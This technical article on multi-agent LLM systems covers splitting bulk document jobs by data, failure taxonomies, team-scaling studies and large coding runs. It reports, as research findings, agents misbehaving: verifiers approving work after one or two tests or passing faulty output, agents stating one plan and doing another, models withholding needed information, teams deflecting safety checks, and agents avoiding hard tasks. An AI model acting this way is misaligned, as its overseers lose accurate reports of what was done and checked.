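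Anthropic doesn't publish token counts for the experiment or name the model, so the result is good evidence that the problem occurs, but not of its usual size. The principle fits bulk document work well. An agent redacting a record needs only the instructions and that record, so the context boundaries lie between records. An agent working on contracts might need each contract together with its appendices, because the definitions are often at the back.

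Anthropic also warns that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, and often take longer overall despite working in parallel. Moonshot's speed-ups and APWA's processing of 4,096 records in under four minutes seem to conflict with this, but the difference is probably how much the agents have to exchange. Anthropic attributes the extra tokens to duplicated context, messages between agents and summaries for handoffs. Workers that redact separate records send each other nothing and duplicate only the instructions.

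### Where separate roles help

Roles are useful when agents need different tools. Anthropic has found that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Its example is a system that works with a customer database, a marketing platform and a messaging service, each with 10 to 15 operations, some of which look alike. Giving each platform its own agent solves this problem, but then the orchestrator has to send every request to the right agent. Magentic-One's Orchestrator failed to do this with only two agents to choose from. A less drastic option is to let one agent look up tools as it needs them, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85%.

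Conflicting instructions are another good reason to split work by role. Anthropic contrasts a customer support agent, which should be patient and sympathetic, with a code reviewer, which should be critical. A redaction job can contain a similar conflict between removing anything doubtful and keeping the text readable. Two agents with one aim each may do better than one that has to weigh both.

Verification is probably the strongest case for a separate role. A verifier needs only the finished work and the criteria, so little information can be lost when the work is handed over. According to Anthropic, the main danger is that a verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves everything. Anthropic recommends stating exactly which tests the verifier must run.

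On a large job, the verifier's work also needs to be split by data. An agent asked to check a table of 4,096 records may look at only the first few. If the harness starts one check per record and supplies the original and redacted text, no verifier can skip records. The run then has 8,192 small assignments, one per record for each of the two roles.

### How to split by data

The first decision is how much input to give each worker. This unit should contain everything the worker needs, and beyond that its size is largely a question of cost. Suppose the instructions are 300 tokens long and each record is 200. With one record per call, the workers read about 2 million tokens in total, of which 1.2 million are the same instructions repeated. Ten records per call reduces the total to about 940,000, but a failed call then affects ten records, and the model has to avoid mixing them up. For short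 records, a builder might start with one per call and enlarge the unit only if the bill is too high.

The orchestrator then writes the subtask template, as Rose and colleagues call the single instruction that the harness fills in for every row. For the redaction job, with placeholders in braces, it could look like this:

```
For each row of the table "records":
  Replace every item of personal data in the text with
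  its category. Return id, text and found.
  id:   {id}
  text: {text}
```

An APWA template includes fields for the kind of agent that should do the work and the tools it may use.

Every worker also repeats any mistake in the template. If the template omits a category of personal data, all 4,096 workers will fail to remove it. Testing the template on twenty varied records first, and reading the results, takes very little work compared with the full run.

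#### Keeping the data out of the orchestrator's context

APWA stores the records in a data table, a read-only sequence in which every record has the same fields and types. Besides the row count and a preview, the manager can request the most common values in a column, a random sample or the rows that meet a condition. Most of this information takes up little room in the context window, however long the table is.

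Previewing a random sample is safer than previewing the first few rows. If the first 3,000 records are in English and the rest in Spanish, a manager that previews only the top of the table will write a template for English. Counting the values in a language column, if there is one, would reveal the Spanish records.

The other systems also limit what enters the orchestrator's context. In *WideSeek-R1*, the lead agent's only tool is the one that starts subagents, so web pages never enter its context. Moonshot's subagents return only the results relevant to the task, without their search records.

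Even if the orchestrator receives a list of identifiers instead of the records, the list can be too long. An identifier such as "chapter-12-passage-0347" might take ten tokens, so a million of them would take 10 million tokens, ten times the context window of GPT-5.4 mini. Gibbon's 2,588 identifiers would take only about 26,000 tokens, which fits easily, but the harness resends the conversation with each call, so after 40 calls the model has processed more than a million tokens of identifiers.

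The model must also find and copy the right identifiers without skipping any. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* They gave models long lists of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. GPT-4o mini made no mistakes on lists of up to 16,000 tokens, but was right only 60% of the time at 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 91% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000. GPT-4o was right every time. These models are from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. But an ordinary loop in the harness can go through a million identifiers without missing one, so there is little reason to give the task to a model.

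#### Combining in rounds

Redaction takes one round, after which code joins the results to the original table. Summarising Gibbon takes five rounds. In the first, the harness applies a template to all 2,588 passages and stores the summaries in a new table. Code then matches each summary to its source passage to find which part it belongs to, and groups the summaries by part into a table of 296 rows, each with about nine summaries. A second template turns each row into a summary of that part, and the process repeats for chapters, volumes and the whole work.

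No worker has to read much at any stage. A volume averages about 12 chapters, so if each summary is 150 tokens, the worker that summarises a volume reads about 1,800 tokens. A single call that combined all the passage summaries would read 388,000 tokens.

APWA never changes a table after creating it. Each operation creates a new table, and the system records which tables and operations produced it. If a later table is lost, the harness can rebuild it from the earlier ones. Workers also can't overwrite each other's results, so APWA doesn't need to merge conflicting edits the way MegaAgent does.

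### What a data split can lose

A data split assumes that workers can handle their pieces separately and that something can put the results together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues provide a way to describe what happens when this is only partly true. They compare the score of a divided run with the score of the correct answer and call the ratio the system's fidelity, ρ. It is the product of three ratios:

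ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

The definitions start from the case where every worker returns the best possible output for its piece in the required format. Even a perfect combining step might not recover the full answer from these outputs, because some of the information was in the connections between pieces. ρ_task is the share of the score that a perfect combining step could recover. A real combining step may do worse with the same outputs, and ρ_aggregator is its score divided by that of the perfect one. Real workers also make mistakes, and ρ_model is the score with their actual outputs divided by the score with the best possible outputs.

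If the three ratios are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps their product, about 68% of the ideal score. The researchers also write each loss as −log ρ, which turns the product into a sum. They informally call the losses task noise, aggregator noise and model noise.

Smaller pieces usually reduce model noise, because models make more mistakes on long inputs, but they can increase task noise by cutting more connections. Division provably outperforms a single model on long enough inputs if the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to length and the loss per piece stays below a fixed limit. The proof depends mostly on the first assumption. It also shows only that the divided system will be better than the single model. Both could be useless by then, because fidelity falls exponentially even when a logarithmic loss grows only in proportion to length. Redaction avoids this problem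 because its score is roughly an average over records, and a mistake in one doesn't spoil the others.

#### Results on six tasks

Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on five of their six tasks show the main patterns. The scores are F1 for the open questions, ROUGE for the summaries, and accuracy for the other tasks.

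| Task | Whole input at once | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best piece size | Pieces of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) | 0.91 |
| Find the *k*th smallest or largest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) | 0.39 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) | 0.41 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) | 0.21 |
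| Identify a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) | 0.17 |

Looking up a key works with almost any piece size because only one piece contains the answer. On the number task, dividing the list helped so much that GPT-4o mini scored at least 0.45 with every piece size, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the whole list. On questions and summaries, medium-sized pieces did best, and very small ones did worse than the undivided text. On questions, pieces of 64,000 tokens also scored below the undivided text.

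The last task is to name a character whose lines appear in a script with the name masked. The clues are in how other characters talk to and about that person throughout the script. Splitting the script into small pieces separates these clues, and no division beat reading the script in one go. For this kind of job, the better options are to use the largest piece the model can handle or to look for a different way to organise the work.

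When the researchers overlapped the pieces by 1,000 tokens, most of Llama's scores on four tasks barely changed, though with 16,000-token pieces its score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap can keep a sentence at a boundary intact, but it can't connect a clue near the start of a text with one near the end.

Some dependences can be handled with an extra round. Suppose the user wants each person in the redacted records to have the same code everywhere, so that "Maria Lopez" is always PERSON_17. Workers that each see one record can't coordinate this, but they can list the names they find. A script then removes duplicates and assigns the codes, and a second round of workers applies them. Deciding whether "M. Lopez" is the same person would still require a model, but it would need to compare only the names and a little surrounding text. Dependences that need a continuous exchange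 between workers are harder, and APWA has no channel for one because its workers communicate only with the manager.

#### Choosing the piece size

The best piece size varied with both the model and the task. For summaries it was 4,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba, and 8,000 for Llama. To save compute, Xu, Zhu and colleagues tried each size on a few random documents instead of all of them and chose the one that worked best.

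With three documents per size, the method sometimes chose badly. For Llama on open questions, it chose pieces of 2,000 tokens and scored 0.55, when the best possible score was 0.63. Five documents were enough to find the best size in that case, but Llama's summaries needed ten. Testing ten documents per size adds little work to a job with thousands of documents, and a builder can use the same trial to check the template.

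#### Asking workers for the right thing

Errors in combining results often start in the instructions to the workers. For example, a user might want the second-smallest number in a list split between two workers, one with 3, 8 and 20 and the other with 5, 9 and 11. If each worker is told to return the second-smallest number in its own piece, the combining step gets 8 and 9 and can't recover the correct answer, 5. It can find the 5 if each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, which gives it 3, 8, 5 and 9.

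Xu, Zhu and colleagues had a planner model rewrite the instructions in this way. On the number task and on multiple-choice questions, the rewritten prompts clearly did better than prompts that passed the user's question to every worker. But the planner's prompts also need checking. In one example, a question about how people plan to dress for a graduation had four possible answers, and the planner told each worker to concentrate on details relevant to one of them. This could lead a worker to leave out evidence for the others.

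Code should do the combining step when it is a calculation like this one. Summarizing needs a model, and errors can then build up from one level to the next. When Rose and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini as manager and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano for the workers, the Gibbon summaries scored 0.47 for passages, 0.31 for parts, 0.23 for chapters and 0.20 for both volumes and the whole work. The volume summaries were missing in 22% of these runs.

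The scores at different levels aren't strictly comparable, because each level has its own reference summaries. They also don't always decline at higher levels. With GPT-5.4 mini in both positions, the scores for *Romeo and Juliet* rose from 0.35 for scenes to 0.51 for the whole play. Gibbon is much longer and has two more levels, and a fault in a chapter summary can affect every summary built on it. Good passage summaries don't guarantee a good summary of the book, so for a job like this, a builder should read some summaries from each level before starting the next.

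## How coordination breaks down during a run

A run can fail even when the work has been divided sensibly. In a framework such as Magentic-One, the orchestrator decides before every step which agent to call, what to tell it, whether the run is making progress and whether to stop. Over 50 steps, that makes 200 decisions. If the orchestrator got each one right 99% of the time, only 13% of runs would be free of mistakes. Many mistakes are harmless because a later step can correct them, so identifying the ones that cause failures requires traces of real runs.

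### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known collection of traces from multi-agent runs is *MAD*, by Cemri and colleagues. It contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including Magentic-One, MetaGPT and ChatDev, running five models on eight benchmarks. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

Six experts began with about 150 traces and no fixed list of faults. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into types. Three of them then labelled the same traces separately and rewrote unclear definitions until their labels largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

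κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the traces at scale. On traces that people had also labelled, it matched their labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better measure because most of the 14 failures are absent from any given trace, so a labeller who marked no failures would also match most of the labels.

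| Failure | Share | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The output breaks a stated requirement |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | An agent takes over another agent's job |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Finished work starts again |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | An agent returns to an earlier state of the discussion |
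| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | The conversation continues after the work is done |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3%** | |
| Resetting the conversation | 2.2% | The exchange restarts for no reason |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | An agent guesses at an unclear request |
| Derailing | 7.4% | The agents drift to a different goal |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | An agent has a needed fact and doesn't pass it on |
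| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | A correct suggestion has no effect |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2% | An agent states one plan and carries out another |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | The run ends with work outstanding |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks, or a check covers only part of the output |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A check passes faulty work |

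These figures are from the October 2025 version of the paper. An earlier version, with about 200 traces, reported 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those numbers. The percentages add up to 100%, so they show each category's share of all labels, not the proportion of runs with each fault. A run can have several labels, and a common label isn't necessarily a common cause of failure.

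The models, which include GPT-4o, are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer ones and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification best distinguished the two groups. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps, the most frequent label in the older data, were common in both groups, appearing in 59% of failed runs and 71% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. They may therefore be a poor predictor of failure, since an agent exploring a problem often has to go back over its work.

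The same paper reports shares for individual failures, supposedly from its own runs. The shares for the second category and several individual modes match Cemri and colleagues' figures to the decimal, so they were presumably copied and don't confirm the older data.

### Whom to call

The simplest routing mistake is sending a request to an agent that can't carry it out, as Magentic-One's Orchestrator did when it confused its Coder with its ComputerTerminal. In the trace, the reply doesn't address the request, and the orchestrator sends a similar one again. If every assignment names the tool it needs, ordinary code in the harness can catch many of these mistakes by checking the agent's tool list and rejecting the assignment if the tool is missing.

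Routing between stages of a procedure is harder to check. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues studied it in simulated customer service in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026). They used LangGraph, a framework in which a developer lays out a procedure as a graph. Each node holds the instructions for one stage, and at a fork an extra model call picks the next node. Their insurance procedure had 55 nodes and six forks. If the routing call misclassified a claim at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions, reached the wrong decision about coverage and left the claim unresolved.

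Each message in a misrouted run may look reasonable by itself. Someone reading the trace should look for the first routing decision that doesn't fit what the customer said, because everything after it follows from that decision.

Routing gets harder still when agents belong to different owners and keep their data private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds two failures for this setting, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", that have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. Both concern finding a suitable agent. But it also finds that lost history, reset conversations and repeated steps don't arise in the same form when each agent holds its own context.

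A job with thousands of similar records can avoid most routing, because a single template covers them all.

### What to tell the agent

A run can fail even though its trace contains the necessary fact, because the fact is in the wrong agent's history. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor agent was trying to log in to a service with the wrong kind of username. Another agent had access to the documentation, which said that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

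More capable models don't necessarily share information better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task where agents had to help each other maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication protocols roughly doubled the results of models that had trouble with the task itself, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information.

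Vague instructions can also lead agents to duplicate work. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 description of its research system, agents were researching the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others did the same research on current supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

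#### Testing how orchestrators write instructions

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model can work out what each agent needs to know. Each of its 110 scenarios has two to six roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on how to format prompts, which may seem useful to the model writing the instructions but doesn't help the agents that receive them.

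The model does each scenario in two ways, once by listing which pieces each role should get and once by writing the actual instructions. A program then checks for phrases that distinguish each piece from the others. A required piece counts as present if at least 70% of its distinctive wording appears, and an unwanted piece counts as leaked if 30% or more appears. The model passes only if every role gets all the pieces it needs and no others.

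Across 33 commercial models, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, while two versions of the newer GPT-5.6 reached 42.7% and 35.7%. Responses averaged 2.18 cases of giving a role a piece it shouldn't have had, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5.

The pass rates probably understate how well the models judge which role needs which information. With four roles and ten pieces of information, a model makes 40 such decisions and must get all of them right to pass. If errors were independent, a model that got 95.7% of the decisions right would pass about 17% of the time, and one that got 98.8% right would pass 62% of the time. The benchmark also stops before any agent acts on its instructions, so it doesn't measure how often a leak or an omission would spoil the job. A missing requirement can spoil a whole run, but an extra paragraph of formatting advice may do little harm.

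#### Tracing a failure to a missing fact

*Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such gaps in traces. For each bad decision, a model records what information the decision required, what the agent received, what was missing and where it first went missing. In the paper's example, an agent reports a company's revenue without the year. Other agents pass the figure on, and one compares it with revenue from a different year. Three agents appear to have made mistakes, but requiring a year with every revenue figure fixes all of them.

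The system then proposes changes to the harness. It checks that each change is valid, tries it on a few tasks, and tests the changes that pass on a larger, separate set. Lin and colleagues kept the models, roles and lines of communication fixed. On average, the changes reduced failures between agents by 25.5% and failures of group coordination by 29.1%, but failures within a single agent by only 7.7%. A better harness can therefore prevent many coordination failures, though most remained.

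### Whether the run is making progress

An orchestrator that judges progress from the conversation can easily mistake activity for results, as with the continual paging through Gibbon's passages. A check for repeated tool calls would also have missed that case, because every call opened a new document.

Counting finished work is more reliable. In the Gibbon run, the number of completed summaries would have stayed at zero while token use climbed into the millions. For redaction, the harness can count the records with a valid output, without relying on a model's judgment, and stop or restart a worker if the count doesn't rise within a set number of calls.

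Loops are easier to recognise in conversations. In one travel booking described by Dennis and colleagues, the agent asked the customer the same question three times before offering any options. The router kept sending the conversation around a cycle in the graph between gathering information and assessing it. A limit on visits to each node would end the loop, but the harness would still need a rule for what happens next.

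A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions is harder to find. An agent may write that it will now process records 501 to 600 and then reopen records 1 to 100. If the orchestrator reads only the agent's message, the run seems on schedule, but a count of the stored results would show that it isn't.

### When to stop, and who checks

Runs can end too early or continue too long, and in Cemri and colleagues' data, continuing too long was twice as common. When agents fail to detect when they should stop, they waste tokens, but the user may still get a complete result. Stopping early, as MegaAgent's summarising run did, is more damaging because it leaves work undone.

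Reviewing agents often focus on what is easy to check. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a chess program written by ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. The program passed review because the code compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The trace of such a run shows a review, an approval and a normal ending, but the approval is weak evidence that the program works unless the trace also shows which tests the reviewer ran.

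ChatDev struggled partly because a subordinate agent could close a discussion before its superior had agreed. Cemri and colleagues tightened the role instructions to give the superior the final say. With the same model, ChatDev then produced working programs for 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%) instead of eight (25.0%), a difference that could easily be luck. A larger change to the workflow, which sent work back until a senior agent confirmed that it met every review comment, brought the total to 13.

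Adding reviewers can also make each agent less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

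The study concerns safety problems, but a phone number left in a redacted record is a similar case. If a worker leaves the check to a reviewer and the reviewer relies on the worker to have done it, the number may well get through. Making one agent explicitly responsible for each record seems more likely to work than asking the whole team to be careful.

### What extra agents cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of team designs. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for all designs. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

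The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team debates in rounds, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and also debates.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
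| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Reported overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failed tasks relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The last row, which follows from the success rates, shows that the widely quoted factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The 17.2 is their figure for trace-level error amplification, which they define as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. It is unclear what this figure measures for independent agents, since they don't communicate and the paper records a coordination failure rate of 0% for them.

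The paper describes overhead as extra tokens, but its percentages match the increase in turns. For example, 27.7 turns is 285% more than 7.2. Separate figures suggest that a centralised team had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and a hybrid team about a fifth. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the statement that all designs had the same total of reasoning tokens. It is clear enough that teams have more overhead than a single agent, but the percentages are not a reliable basis for forecasting a bill.

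#### The task matters more than the average

On average, teams did no better than single agents. The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
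| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

On the Finance Agent benchmark, different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On the PlanCraft benchmark, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although they all could already see the inventory. Their discussion used up budget needed for the work.

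An orchestrator helped agents keep track of earlier facts, reducing failures to use them to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. The coordination failure rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents could also talk to each other. This difference supports APWA's choice to let workers communicate only with the manager.

Kim and colleagues' independent teams did poorly, but their agents made overlapping attempts at one problem and had no way to choose between their answers. Those results don't count against splitting data among agents, because workers redacting separate records don't produce conflicting answers.

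#### How firm the scaling rules are

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the success rate from 19 terms, such as the number of tools and the number of agents. Its best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

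The threshold is the ratio of two fitted coefficients. The coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, with a p-value of 0.487, so an effect this large would often appear by chance if the true effect were zero. The other coefficient, −0.236, measures how the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. Its p-value is 0.004, but it is no longer significant at the usual 5% level after a correction for testing 19 terms, or when the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from six benchmarks.

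The single agent's score passes both tests. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the threshold, but the positive coefficient mainly shows that teams succeed more often on tasks that a single agent handles well. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658).

The regression explained about 37% of the variation in success on held-out combinations. A simpler version explained 36% using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, so the coordination measures added very little. Each measure has one value per team design, the same on every benchmark, which limits how much variation it can explain.

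The practical advice is more reliable than the individual coefficients. The regression correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, and the 45% threshold was right in 15 of 16 cases on the two coding benchmarks. The threshold is a reasonable cue to try one agent first, but it can't replace examining the task. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet an orchestrator helped greatly on one and hurt on the other.

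#### Is eight the right team size?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. They found that teams of around eight agents were the most efficient, defining efficiency as total tokens divided by the number of agents.

This measure can favour a larger team even when the team makes the job more expensive. Suppose a job needs a fixed number of tokens *a*, each agent adds *b*, and communication adds *c* for every possible pairing, roughly the square of the team size:

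total tokens = *a* + *bn* + *cn*²

tokens per agent = *a*/*n* + *b* + *cn*

Tokens per agent are lowest at *n* = √(*a*/*c*). If *a* is 64,000 and *c* is 1,000, that minimum is at eight agents. But even without the *b* term, eight agents use 128,000 tokens in total, while one uses 65,000. Wu and colleagues' measurements follow the same general pattern, with total tokens rising at every size while tokens per agent fall and then rise.

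Eight agents is not the cheapest team size, and the experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best. Kim and colleagues measured success with up to nine agents. One older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, peaked at seven agents, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five in a centralised team. These limits apply to agents that collaborate on one problem, so neither study gives a reason to stop at eight workers when each has separate records.

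### Whether to coordinate at all

Anthropic's research system is the usual example of a team that works well. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, it outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's own research evaluation. One question asked for the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent failed because it searched for them one after another, while the team divided up the companies, which is close to a data split.

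The team may also have won partly by reading more. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of a web research benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues matched budgets to try to remove this advantage, and their teams gained little on web research. The extra tokens may still be worth paying for when the question is valuable, but the team's win doesn't show that coordination is the better use of a fixed budget.

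In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird in which one agent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. and another makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each agent made choices that its instructions didn't cover, and the agent that combines the parts has to deal with the conflict. Yan recommended using one agent with a continuous history, and a model to compress that history when it gets too long. In a 2026 follow-up, Yan accepted more uses for extra agents, such as review and advice, but still preferred to leave the writing to one agent.

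Researchers looking up different companies can easily combine their findings, but programmers changing the same product have to agree on many small choices. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

Dennis and colleagues argue more broadly against orchestration. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a whole customer-service procedure in one prompt and compared it with the same model under LangGraph, which showed it only the instructions for the current stage. Each version handled 200 simulated conversations for each of three procedures. A model scored the conversations, and those that scored 3 or lower out of 5 for task completion counted as failures.

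| Procedure | One prompt: failures | LangGraph: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

The judge was also a Claude model and might have been biased towards text that Claude wrote freely. When GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations, 11 of 15 comparisons still favoured the single prompt and none favoured LangGraph, although the difference in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared. The single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much because the harness had to send the whole procedure with every call.

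The experiment shows that splitting a procedure into stages can hide information the model needs, and that each routing call is another opportunity for error. It doesn't test whether several agents are better than one, because LangGraph controlled only one model. If a worker's instructions for redacting, checking and formatting a record fit comfortably in one prompt, there is little reason to have an orchestrator choose among them. These findings apply to the design of each worker and are not a reason to avoid running 4,096 of them.

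### What large coding runs changed

Coordination is especially hard in large programming projects, because hundreds of agents may change the same files. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described its attempts at such projects in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). At first, all agents had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file and locked a task while working on it. Some held their locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

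Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the shared file since that agent last read it. This removed the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard parts, much as in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

The version that worked separated planning from execution. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker stayed on one task until it was done and didn't coordinate with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with a fresh context. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it became a bottleneck. With this design, agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote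 more than a million lines of code.

Cursor's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), reported that demanding perfect code at every step also slowed the run. A small error could stop everything, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors and suggested a final pass to clean them up. This suits code because a later test can reveal an error, but it would be risky for redaction unless the final pass also compared every record with the original.

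Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used even less central control in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). Sixteen agents ran in separate containers, without an orchestrator. To claim a task, an agent created a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system rejected the second claim, and the second agent chose another task. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux on three kinds of processor.

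Carlini's 16 agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling Linux was one big task, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an existing compiler that was known to work. The harness compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. This split the work by file, so different agents could look for different bugs.

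Neither company ran a controlled comparison of its designs, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed. Programming also has an advantage over many document jobs, because compilers and tests can reject bad work without relying on a model's judgment. New features in Carlini's compiler still often broke old ones towards the end. Carlini added automatic tests that blocked any change that broke working code, so the agents did not have to agree on whether a change was safe.

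## Why large structured outputs come out malformed

A JSON parser is usually the first automatic check in a document job, and large outputs often fail it. A language model writes JSON one token at a time, like any other text, and in ordinary generation any step can produce a token that breaks the format.

### Kinds of malformed output

The examples below use a shortened redaction record.

| Fault | Example | Result |
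|---|---|---|
| Truncation | `[{"id": 7, "found": 2}, {"id": 8, "fo` | Doesn't parse |
| Missing bracket | `[{"id": 7, "found": 2}, {"id": 8, "found": 0]` | Doesn't parse |
| Trailing comma | `{"id": 7, "found": 2,}` | Doesn't parse |
| Unescaped character | `{"id": 7, "text": "She said "no""}` | Doesn't parse |
| Commentary | `Here is the record: {"id": 7, "found": 2}` | Doesn't parse |
| Wrong field name | `{"id": 7, "count": 2}` | Parses, but should fail the schema |
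| Wrong type | `{"id": 7, "found": "two"}` | Parses, but fails the schema |
| Omitted item | `[{"id": 7, "found": 2}, {"id": 9, "found": 0}]` | Parses and usually passes the schema |

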